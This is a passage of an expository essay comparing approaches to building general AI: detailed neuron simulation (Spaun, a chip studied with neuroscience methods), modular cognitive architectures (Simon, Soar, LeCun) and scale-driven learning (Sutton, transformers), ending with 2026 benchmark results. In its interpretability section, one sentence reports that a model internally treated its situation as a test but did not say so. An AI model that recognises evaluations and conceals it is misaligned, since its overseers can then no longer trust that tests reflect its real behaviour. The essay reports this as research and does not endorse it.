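Simulating the 100 neurons takes roughly 21,000 operations per one-millisecond step, while the single line needs one multiplication and one addition. About 20,000 of those operations come from multiplying each of the 100 × 100 = 10,000 recurrent weights by the sending cell's signal and adding up the results. Updating the voltages and synaptic currents and checking the thresholds takes roughly another 1,000. A careful programmer can avoid most of this work by computing x̂ once per step and passing it to every neuron.

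| Version | Operations per step | Operations per simulated second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 spiking neurons, every weight computed separately | about 21,000 | about 21 million |
| 100 spiking neurons, x̂ computed once and shared | about 1,000 | about 1 million |
| x ← x + u·dt | 2 | 2,000 |

The single line needs about 1/500 as much computation as even the efficient version of the network. The network's neurons are also point neurons, the kind of spiking neuron that takes the least computation to simulate.

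The short version leaves out the network's drift, noise and partial failures. The decoded position never equals the true one exactly, and the feedback turns any error into movement. If the feedback is too weak by a fraction ε, the eyes return to the centre with a time constant of τ/ε, so an error of 1% gives 10 seconds. People's eyes do drift slowly towards the centre in complete darkness. The network also adds up the random variation in its spikes along with the signal, so the typical error grows with the square root of time. Unlike the single line, which either runs or doesn't, the network can partially fail. If damage removes a tenth of the feedback evenly across all eye positions, the time constant falls to about one second, and the eyes can't hold a gaze to the side until the remaining synapses adjust.

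A neurologist who wants to know why a patient's eyes drift after a brainstem injury needs the network. An engineer aiming a camera is better off without drift or noise. A programmer could imitate typical drift by adding a leak and some random noise to the single line, using a few more operations per step, but someone would first have to measure the size of the leak in a living animal. Only the network can predict how the leak changes when particular cells die. The network and the single line are functionally equivalent, within a small tolerance, for short movements in a healthy animal, but not once the inputs include damage.

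### Spaun

*A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith, Stewart and colleagues, 2012) describes Spaun, a model with 2.5 million spiking neurons built using the same framework. Spaun takes images of 28 by 28 pixels as input and answers by writing with a simulated arm. It performs eight tasks without any change to the model, and an image at the start specifies the task. It can copy a handwritten digit in the original style, recognise a digit, learn which of three choices brings the most reward, and repeat a list. It can also count, answer questions about a list, infer a rule from examples, and complete number patterns modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test.

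The team worked from functions down to neurons. They gave Spaun parts with defined jobs that several tasks share, including a visual system that compresses images, a working memory, a motor system and a mechanism for selecting actions. They matched each part to a brain region, using evidence about what that region does and how it connects to others. Then they used optimisation to find synaptic weights that made the neurons carry out each job. They could have trained the weights with a biologically plausible learning rule, but optimisation was more efficient.

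Spaun's memory for lists shows how the parts work together. When the digit 2 appears third in a list, the visual system compresses the image into a pattern of activity, and another part converts that into a pattern for the concept TWO. Spaun combines TWO with a pattern for the third position, using a mathematical operation called convolution, and adds the result to one memory trace that holds the whole list. To recall the list, it extracts the item at each position in turn and sends the matching commands to the arm. Like people, Spaun remembers the first and last items best. Eliasmith and colleagues compared it with 22 average scores from a study of human memory, and 17 fell within the model's 95% confidence intervals.

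Spaun scored 88% on the pattern-completion task, after an adjustment to make the scores comparable, while people averaged 89% on similar problems. It recognised 94% of handwritten digits it had not seen before, compared with about 98% for people. It cannot learn a completely new task, and its concepts hardly extend beyond the digits 0 to 9. Its connection weights change in only one of its eight tasks, the one with three choices.

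*How to build large, multi-scale, functional brain models* (Eliasmith, 2014) contrasts Spaun with the larger, more complex models from the Human Brain Project and IBM, which showed no interesting perceptual, motor or cognitive behaviour. Eliasmith argues that the lack of such behaviour makes these models hard to compare with much of what researchers know about the brain. *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, by the philosopher Miłkowski (2015), compares Spaun with Blue Brain and concludes that an explanatory model should contain only the details causally relevant to what it explains.

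Spaun's abilities came from its functional design. Its simulated neurons let the team compare the model with recordings from real brains, and they give its responses realistic timing. Someone who wanted only the eight tasks could run the underlying equations without any spikes, as with the eye-position circuit. Modellers could also find out which details matter by replacing one part at a time with a simpler or more detailed version and checking whether the behaviour changes. However, Spaun gives little help with abilities that nobody can yet specify, such as learning new tasks.

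### A processor with nothing hidden

The builders of the eye-position circuit and Spaun knew the function before they chose the neurons. Nobody knows the functions of most of the cortex, and one hope is that researchers will find them once they have enough data about the cells. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested that hope on a microprocessor whose design was already known.

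Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari Video Game System. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced how its 3,510 main transistors connect, which gave Jonas and Kording the equivalent of a perfect connectome. A simulation built from that map could start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and it showed the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. They treated the games as behaviours and applied standard neuroscience methods to the results.

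In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether each game got as far as drawing its first frame. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one, while 1,565 made no difference. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) Each transistor is part of a simple circuit, such as one that adds two numbers, and different programs depend on different circuits. No transistor is specific to one game, but a neuroscientist might conclude from these results that the 186 included "Donkey Kong transistors".

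The other methods had similar problems. Some transistors switched at rates that varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of how regions influence each other found some real connections and missed others. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, even though the chip has only one physical type. Another analysis detected the clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but Jonas and Kording thought that even this did little to explain how the chip processes information.

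An engineer would explain the chip as a hierarchy. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, executes it using units such as the adder, and stores the result. Adders consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Researchers use the standard methods to find correlations between activity and behaviour, or parts that a behaviour needs, but neither kind of finding directly reveals that hierarchy. Every game also uses many functions at once, so no experiment isolated a single one. Jonas and Kording say that better theories would have helped, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for them.

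This result is a problem for copying functions as well as for understanding simulations, because a builder first has to find out what the functions are. It also partly supports simulation. The simulated chip ran the games correctly even though the simulation program contained no description of the chip's hierarchy, much as Sandberg and Bostrom expect a brain emulation to work from a parts list and local rules. The chip simulation worked because the map was complete and the rule for a transistor is simple and exactly known. Neuroscientists have neither a complete map of a human brain nor such a rule for its neurons.

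Brains also differ from chips in ways that might make them easier or harder to understand. Neurons are noisy and analogue, have far more inputs than transistors, and work in parallel on a much larger scale. The brain evolved over a very long time, while a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. Jonas and Kording accept that these differences are a reason for caution. Brain regions may also be more specialised than regions of the chip, which would make some of the methods more informative on brains. In most other respects the chip should be the easier case, since it is small, deterministic and open to any experiment. Jonas and Kording see little reason to think their methods would do better on brains. But they applied the methods naively, and a team that combined them with good hypotheses might have learned more.

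### Networks with every weight visible

Artificial neural networks are a closer comparison, because training rather than a human designer sets their connections. Researchers can read every weight and record every unit, so they have complete data here too. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to explain these networks.

The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic long aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that a complete account has proved difficult, and that over the past year the team has moved towards work that can help with AI safety within about 18 months. The team also changed direction because more capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and because it needs to investigate cases in which models have misbehaved.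 Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has made a similar change. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes it as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to goals that researchers can test on current models.

Researchers in this field also risk finding structure that means nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans showed apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper reports that several popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. The supposed Donkey Kong transistors are a similar false discovery, and in each case the researchers could recognise the error only because they already knew the truth.

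More abstract descriptions have been easier to obtain. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains one language model to describe another model's internal activity in words, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description must contain more information about the activity. The method revealed cases in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented its situation as a test but did not say so. Lindsey considers such tools promising but not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. They describe what a model represents at a given moment and omit most of how it computes that representation, roughly as Marr's followers recommend.

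Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire are more optimistic about the units. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, blames much of the earlier confusion on weak tools and design flaws in older networks, and writes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that the neurons in language models are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. Cammarata offers the broader view as a working hypothesis, but if it is right, complete data may be more useful than the experience with the chip suggests, at least for artificial networks, whose units are far simpler than living neurons.

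### What unlimited experiments could add

Defenders of detailed simulation can reply that a working simulation would be much easier to study than a living brain. Researchers could record every cell, change one synapse and rerun the simulation from exactly the same state as often as they liked, which they could not do with an animal. This might let them find the brain's functions faster than other methods would.

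Jonas and Kording already had that freedom with their chip, and it did not help much with the methods they used, but they suggest better experiments. For instance, disabling a transistor would have shown them much more if they could have controlled exactly which instructions the processor was carrying out. Researchers could similarly control a brain simulation's inputs and internal state, although they would still need some idea of what to look for.

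Sandberg and Bostrom's plan to simplify a working emulation by removing mechanisms doesn't require anyone to understand what each part does, but the chip shows that the result would depend on which tests are used. Any one of 1,565 transistors could fail and the three games would still draw a first frame. That doesn't show that the games would start if all 1,565 failed together, or that other programs would still run. A brain has a much larger range of behaviour, so someone simplifying an emulation of one would need to decide which abilities to test before deciding which details to remove.

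## The case for composing intelligence from modules

Composition means building a complex ability by combining simpler parts according to rules. Eliasmith's team gave Spaun its abilities by dividing the work among connected parts. Advocates of modules think AGI builders should design this kind of organisation instead of simulating neurons. Each module has a defined job and interface, so an engineer can change it without rebuilding the rest.

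### Watches made of stable parts

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, gave a well-known argument for building things from modules in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. When the phone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora makes stable assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger assembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When the phone interrupts Hora, he loses only the assembly he is working on.

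Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either of them adds a part. Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch, by multiplying three ratios. Hora has to complete 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies, while Tempus completes one. An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and Hora about five. Finally, Tempus gets through all 1,000 parts in only about 43 of every million attempts (0.99^1000), whereas Hora finishes nine assemblies out of ten (0.99^10). Together these give

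(1/111) × (100/5) × (0.99^10 / 0.99^1000) ≈ 3,800

which Simon rounds to 4,000.

The true ratio is about half that. Growney's *Planning for Interruptions* works out the exact expected cost. Let s be the number of assemblies, U the number of parts in each, and p the chance of interruption. A watchmaker needs 1/(1−p)^U attempts on average to finish one assembly, and the average attempt lasts (1−(1−p)^U)/p steps. Multiplying these together, and then by s, gives the expected number of steps:

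T = (s/p) × [1/(1−p)^U − 1]

| | Assemblies (s) | Parts in each (U) | Attempts per watch | Average steps per attempt | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempus | 1 | 1,000 | about 23,200 | 100 | 2,316,000 |
| Hora | 111 | 10 | about 123 | 9.6 | 1,174 |

Tempus therefore takes almost 2,000 times as long. Simon's figure is too high because it counts only five parts for each of Hora's attempts, when most of them succeed and use all ten.

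Either figure depends heavily on the chance of interruption. At 0.1% instead of 1%, the same formula makes Tempus only about 1.5 times slower, and with no interruptions Tempus is slightly faster, because Hora has extra assemblies to join. For someone building a machine, an interruption could be a failed test or a change of plan that forces them to redo work. Modules should therefore help most in projects where such setbacks are common, and building AGI is likely to be one of them.

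### Near-decomposability

Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, cubicles in the same room reach the same temperature in a few hours, but it takes days for the temperature to even out between rooms.

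Let r_ij be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large values of r_ij form square blocks along the diagonal of the matrix, and every value outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. In such a system, each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to predict the building's long-run temperature changes.

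Near-decomposability is thus one way for a system to have scale separation. It also makes a system easier to build and repair. An engineer can test one part without the others, and can replace its insides as long as its overall effect on the rest stays the same. Faults eventually affect the whole system, but they spread slowly, which gives the engineer time to find them.

Simon expected evolved systems to have this structure, because complex forms evolve much faster when they can build on stable intermediate forms. But he noted that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over long distances. If the brain has modules, they may not be compact, physically separable regions.

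### From Minsky's agents to Soar

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, or agents, none of which is intelligent by itself. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder activates others that begin the tower, add blocks and determine when to stop. The agent that adds blocks activates agents that find a block, pick it up and put it in place. Agents can also compete, as when hunger interrupts play. Minsky proposed that memory relies on "K-lines", connections that reactivate the agents that were active when the person solved an earlier, similar problem.

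*Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes a modern version, the Natural Language-based Society of Mind, in which specialised AI agents communicate in ordinary language. Minsky's book contains many such ideas, but not a complete design that someone could run.

Cognitive architectures are working programs that specify how perception, memory and action fit together. Soar, one of the best known, dates from the 1980s. It keeps facts about the current situation in working memory and if-then rules in long-term memory. *Score* (2023) divides Soar's decision cycle into five phases.

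In the input phase, the robot's camera adds the facts that a large block and a small block are on the table. In the elaboration phase, every rule that matches these facts fires. Rules can add conclusions and propose operators, which are possible next steps. Here they propose picking up the large block and picking up the small one. In the decision phase, Soar compares the proposals using stored preferences and selects one. In the application phase, it makes the operator's changes to working memory. In the output phase, it sends the command to the robot's arm, and the cycle starts again.

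If Soar's rules don't favor either block, it reaches an impasse. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), it then creates a substate and selects and applies operators there in the same way until it resolves the impasse. In the substate, the robot might simulate both choices and find that the large block makes a steadier base. Soar's learning mechanism, chunking, turns that result into a new rule, so the robot does not have to work it out again.

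ACT-R, an architecture that psychologists use to model human thought, connects its modules through small buffers for goals, retrieved memories, perception and movement. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) explains that ACT-R selects one rule from those that match the buffers' contents, and that rule changes a buffer, sends a request to a module or starts an action. The time ACT-R takes to retrieve a memory depends on how active that memory is, so researchers can compare its timing with people's.

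The weakness of both architectures is that people traditionally had to write most of the rules. Language models can now supply some of this knowledge. *CogRec* (2025), a recommendation system based on Soar, queries a language model when it reaches an impasse and stores the answer as a rule. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to turn ordinary language into Soar rules. Neither addition required redesigning Soar, because an impasse is a well-defined place to add outside knowledge. However, both shift much of the intelligence into the language model, which nobody designed by hand.

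### Models built from reusable parts

Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman emphasize what a mind knows more than its decision cycle. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), they argue that people learn quickly because they build causal models of the world out of reusable parts. People also start with, or acquire very early, some understanding of physical objects and of other people's goals.

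One of their examples is a handwriting program that Lake, Tenenbaum and another colleague had written, which represents a character as pen strokes and the relations between them. The representation is compositional, because the same strokes can form new characters, and causal, because it describes how a hand produces the character. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar character, the program had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters. It made errors 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people.

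Their other main example is the Atari game *Frostbite*, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's deep Q-network trained on about 924 hours of play and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practised for two hours. A person can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as losing as fast as possible, whereas the network would need retraining. Lake and colleagues attribute the difference to the person's model of objects, causes and goals.

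Later results support only part of that explanation. In 2021, EfficientZero exceeded the average human benchmark across 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. It planned using a model of the game, as Lake and colleagues would recommend, but it learned that model from experience, without built-in concepts of objects or causes.

### Drexler's services

All these designs are for a single mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argues that general intelligence could instead come from a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task, budget and deadline. He calls this proposal comprehensive AI services. For example, one service might propose shapes for an engine part, another might simulate the stresses on them, and a third might check the results against safety rules, with people choosing among the options. If no existing service could do a task,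 a service for developing AI would create a new service for it. The system as a whole would therefore be able to learn new tasks without any single service needing that ability.

Drexler also sees a safety advantage, because a service that designs engine parts does not need long-term goals, and separate services can check one another's work. The proposal depends on a collection of services being able to compete with a single general agent. Large language models have weakened the case for such narrow services, since one model can now translate, write programs and plan. However, developers still connect these models to separate tools such as search engines and calculators, so the idea of defined interfaces has held up better.

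### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a design that combines modules with learning. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules, which could work as follows in a car approaching a junction:

- The configurator sets up the other modules for the task.
- The perception module estimates the current state of the road from the car's sensors.
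- The actor proposes sequences of actions, such as braking or continuing.
- The world model predicts what each sequence would lead to, including several possible outcomes if another car might not stop.
- The cost module gives each outcome a single number. A fixed part measures immediate harm, and a trainable part called the critic predicts future harm.
- Short-term memory keeps track of the states and their costs.

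The actor adjusts its proposals to reduce the predicted cost, carries out the first action in the best sequence, then repeats the process. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, meaning the system can calculate how a small change in a module's input would change its output. The actor can then work backwards from the predicted cost to improve its proposals.

LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) lets the world model leave out details it does not need to predict, such as every leaf on the trees beside a road. For example, encoders turn a piece of video and the piece that follows it into abstract representations. A predictor then learns to estimate the second representation from the first, with an extra variable to represent what is uncertain. The encoders could make this trivially easy by giving every video the same representation, so the training also rewards representations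 that keep information about the video. Several stacked JEPAs could make short-term predictions in detail and long-term ones in outline. People design the division into modules, and the system learns what to represent.

In 2022 LeCun had not worked out how to train the critic, build the configurator or use the memory. Most of the later progress has been on the world model. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, a version of JEPA for planning actions, takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable method that generates pixels takes about four minutes. This is good evidence that abstract prediction saves computation, though 16 seconds is far too slow for driving. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the performance of earlier JEPA planners "promising yet still limited".

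LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now works on world models at a startup, AMI Labs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion and describes current JEPA models as brittle. One reason is that a model can meet conditions it did not see in training. LeCun and colleagues at New York University have developed a world model that responds to such mismatches while planning, according to NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026). *LeWAM* (2026) trains a JEPA world model to predict and act together, which makes the boundary between LeCun's actor and world model less distinct. It includes tests on a physical robot.

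The configurator has developed into a broader proposal. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) combine a system that learns by observing (A), a system that learns by acting (B) and a controller (M) that switches between them. They argue that engineers currently do the controller's job by hand, choosing the data and the order of training. They would set up the three systems with a process modelled on evolution, in which an outer loop selects good starting states and an inner loop learns from experience. They say one of the main obstacles is the lack of effective methods for building such systems at scale, so much of the original design remains a plan four years later.

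### What the parts would have to do

These proposals differ greatly, but they share several parts. A functional specification would state what each part must do instead of how many neurons it should contain.

| Part | What a functional specification would state | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The situations and actions covered, how far ahead it predicts, and the error allowed | LeCun; Lake and colleagues |
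| Working memory | How much it holds, for how long, and which parts can read or change it | Soar; ACT-R; LeCun |
| Long-term memory | How many exposures it needs, which cues retrieve an item, and how much it may forget | Minsky; Soar; ACT-R |
| Goal or value signal | Which outcomes it scores, and who can change the scoring | LeCun's cost module; Soar's preferences |
| Planner | The available actions, the time limit, and how good the plan must be | LeCun's actor; Soar's substates |
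| Learning rule | The data it uses, how fast performance should improve, and which old skills must survive | All except Drexler's, which leaves it to each service |
| Tool interface | The form of requests and replies, the permissions, and what happens after a failure | Drexler; *CogRec* |

Dupoux and colleagues use standard mathematics that keeps some of these parts separate. At time t the world is in state s_t and the agent takes action a_t. The world model M gives the probability of each next state, the policy π chooses the actions, and the reward r scores them. The agent tries to maximise

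J(π) = E[Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t)]

where E means the average over possible outcomes and γ, a number below 1, gives less weight to later rewards. An engineer can change the goal by replacing r while keeping the same world model, much as a person can decide to lose at *Frostbite* without learning the game again.

Park (2026), in *Position*, specifies long-term memory in more detail, as a function that takes the current input E and the stored memory M, and returns a change to the memory and a retrieved item Y. Park lists eight requirements. For example, after a single exposure to E, the memory must return something close to E when given only part of E. It must also keep similar experiences distinct and discard some old associations to make room for new ones.

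Engineers could test any memory system against those three requirements. Some of the others describe how the hippocampus is thought to work. Examples include storing each item under an index that is mostly zeros and strengthening links between entries that are active together. A database might pass every recall test without doing either. So even a functional specification can contain biological assumptions, and a builder needs to check whether each one affects performance.

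### Choosing the boundaries

The main objection is that nobody knows the right way to divide intelligence into modules. Simon called the choice of where to stop dividing a system "somewhat arbitrary". The designs also differ on whether facts need a separate store. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticises LeCun's design for lacking one, because facts must then sit either in the world model's weights, where they are hard to update, or in temporary memory. But a language model's weights hold many facts without a separate store, so it is unclear whether AGI needs one.

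The brain may not provide a clear answer either, because it seems to divide into modules in some places and not in others. In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory published recordings from more than 600,000 neurons across 279 areas of the mouse brain during a simple decision task. Signals related to movement and reward appeared in most of the brain, which makes it harder to assign one function to each region. This does not rule out modules, because a part's activity can vary with something it does not control, as Jonas and Kording found in their microprocessor. Injuries give better evidence of separate functions. Park cites patients with damage to the hippocampus who have trouble remembering events but keep their general knowledge and normal language.

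Supporters of modules can reply that the first division does not have to be right, because engineers can test an interface and change it. Simon's example of a safe shows how much work such tests could save. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so opening it by blind trial would take about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the correct setting, about 500 attempts are enough. A test for each module would work like the click. If a robot keeps dropping cups, engineers can run it in a simulator and give its planner the true positions of the cups. If the robot stops dropping them, the fault is probably in perception or in the information it passes on. If it doesn't, they can look at the planner.

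This works only if a module's performance can be judged separately. A world model might predict most of a scene accurately and still leave out the one detail the planner needs, so engineers also have to test the whole system. Finding good boundaries between modules takes work too. Growney points out that the parable leaves out the time Hora spent working out which assemblies would be stable. In one of Growney's examples, a task takes 100 steps, with a 5% chance of interruption at each. If planning each extra division takes as long as a tenth of a step, the best choice is 50 parts of two steps each. If it takes as long as ten steps, five parts of 20 steps each are better than 50 parts or 10 parts.

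Dividing an AGI into modules could take a great deal of planning, since engineers may have to build and test a whole system to find out that they divided it badly. They may also have to divide it again as computers improve because, as the AI researcher Rich Sutton argues, structure that people build in can stop a system from making full use of more computing power.

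## The case for letting training find the abstractions

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton's alternative is to build in as little as possible and let the system learn the rest. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. The general methods are search (trying many possibilities) and learning (adjusting a system using data or experience).

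In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through huge numbers of moves. This dismayed most computer chess researchers, who had been working on programs that used human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge to reduce the need for search, but the programs that succeeded searched on a large scale and learned to judge positions by playing against themselves.

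In the 1970s the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Entrants that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more computation. Deep learning later used even more computation and less built-in knowledge. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges or simple shapes such as cylinders. Modern networks learn what to look for, and Sutton says their designers build in only a few general ideas, such as convolution, which applies the same detector across the whole image.

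The argument has five premises:

1. Computing power keeps getting cheaper at an exponential rate, so a method that can use more of it will eventually have far more to use.
2. AI researchers often build their own knowledge of a problem into their systems.
3. This helps in the short term.
4. In the long run these systems stop improving, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back progress.
5. Breakthroughs eventually come from scaling up search and learning.

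Sutton adds that what minds know about the world, such as how space and objects work, is too complex for people to write down, so researchers should build into AI systems only the methods for discovering it.

The history supports Sutton best where success is easy to score. A chess program wins or loses, so a computer can try many possibilities and keep whatever works. The winning systems also contained some human design. Grandmasters helped tune how Deep Blue scored positions, and convolution came partly from studies of the visual cortex. The history therefore favours building in less human design, but it doesn't establish how much is still needed.

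Sutton does not discuss brain simulation, but biological detail could be counted as another kind of built-in knowledge, since modellers set the cells and wiring from measurements. Defenders of simulation can reasonably reply that Sutton warns against building in people's theories of how they think, and a copy of the brain's cells doesn't depend on such a theory. However, a simulation uses extra computing power to add detail, whereas search and learning use it to find better solutions. A simulation with plasticity would learn too, but only as well as the modeller's learning rules allowed.

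### What the artificial neuron leaves out

A general learning method still needs something to adjust. In most current AI systems, that is a network of artificial neurons, each of which computes

y = f(Σ w_i·x_i + b)

Here each x_i is an input, w_i is its weight, b is a constant, f is the unit's fixed function and y is its output.

The formula goes back to 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described neurons as logical devices that either fire or don't. In modern notation, their f gives 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose a unit has two inputs that can each be 0 or 1, both weights are 1, and b is −1.5. The unit fires only if both inputs are 1, so it computes the logical operation AND. Changing b to −0.5 makes it compute OR.

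McCulloch and Pitts used fixed connections. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt proposed storing information in adjustable weights, and *Creating Intelligence* (Overmann, 2026) traces today's language models directly back to that idea. Later researchers replaced the all-or-nothing f with functions that change gradually, such as f(z) = max(0, z), which made the weights of large networks much easier to adjust.

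The unit leaves out most of what a biophysical simulation computes:

- **Spikes.** The output is a single number, which at best resembles an average firing rate.
- **Dendrites.** All the inputs add up in one place, so no branch can process its own inputs first.
- **Chemistry.** There are no ion channels or neurotransmitters. One weight replaces everything that determines a synapse's strength.
- **Timing.** The formula has no variable for time, so it cannot distinguish an input that arrives five milliseconds early from one that arrives late.

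Some researchers put spikes or dendrites back into artificial networks, but the standard designs for language models do without them.

### What people choose and what training sets

Today's general-purpose models typically use the transformer, a network design from 2017 (Donoso, *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). To process text, a transformer first divides it into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through many layers, each of which updates every vector in two steps.

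The first step is attention, which brings in information from other tokens. (The word has a different meaning here than in the image networks described earlier.) The layer multiplies each token's vector by three tables of weights to produce three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it compares that token's query q with the key k_j of each token j up to that point. The better the match, the larger the share of token j's value that it adds to the vector it is updating:

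share_j = exp(q·k_j/√d) / Σ_m exp(q·k_m/√d)

Here d is the length of the query, and the division makes the shares add up to 1. In the sentence "The door would not open because it was locked," suppose that when the layer updates "it", the scaled match is 2 for "door" and 0 for "open". If we ignore the other words, "door" gets a share of 0.88 and "open" gets 0.12, so the vector for "it" now contains mostly information about the door.

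The second step, called feed-forward, processes each token's vector separately. It passes the vector through two sets of artificial neurons like the one above and adds the result to the original vector. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are useless. Training compares each prediction with the token that actually came next and computes a loss L, which is larger the less probability the model gave to the right answer. A procedure called backpropagation works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would change the loss. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

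w ← w − η·∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. For example, take a unit that computes y = w·x, with w = 0.5 and x = 2, and suppose the right answer is 3. The unit gives 1, so if the loss is the squared error, it is 4. The slope ∂L/∂w is 2·(1 − 3)·2 = −8. With η = 0.05, the weight rises to 0.9, the output to 1.8, and the loss falls to 1.44. Training a language model repeats this kind of adjustment for billions of weights or more, over an enormous amount of text.

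| Part | What people choose | What training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The rule for comparing queries with keys | Which tokens match, and what information passes between them |
| Feed-forward step | The number of units and the function f | What each unit responds to |
| Whole model | The number of layers, the data and the loss | Every weight, and so the representations in every layer |

Nobody writes a rule linking "it" to "door". According to Donoso, developers usually follow this first stage of training with selected examples of good answers, then human ratings. They also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this method for gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

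### Results by late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the Astra model solved 97.6% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The model also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, where the best previous bound was 240. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* gave Astra a record score on its index of mathematical ability. A quarter of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August, up from 4% in April.

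Models can also complete long software projects. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* tests whether a model can rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from the first half of 2026, rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Its version passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch thinks the job would take a human engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. The model may have seen the original code in training, but models also rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they apparently had.

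ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, shows more closely what a trained model can work out for itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the benchmark's maker, ARC Prize, describes how Astra kept notes in a compact algebraic shorthand of its own. Astra recorded the objects, their positions and the rules of each game, and used these notes to plan its moves. The notes are much like the causal model of objects that Lake and colleagues thought a learner needs, but ARC Prize does not describe anyone building such a model in for these games. Astra had learned from a great deal of human writing and code, though, so it did not have to invent the idea of such notation.

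Models do less well when a computer can't check the answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, on tasks that included designing new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These findings fit the limitation in Sutton's examples, since search and learning both need a way to tell which results are better.

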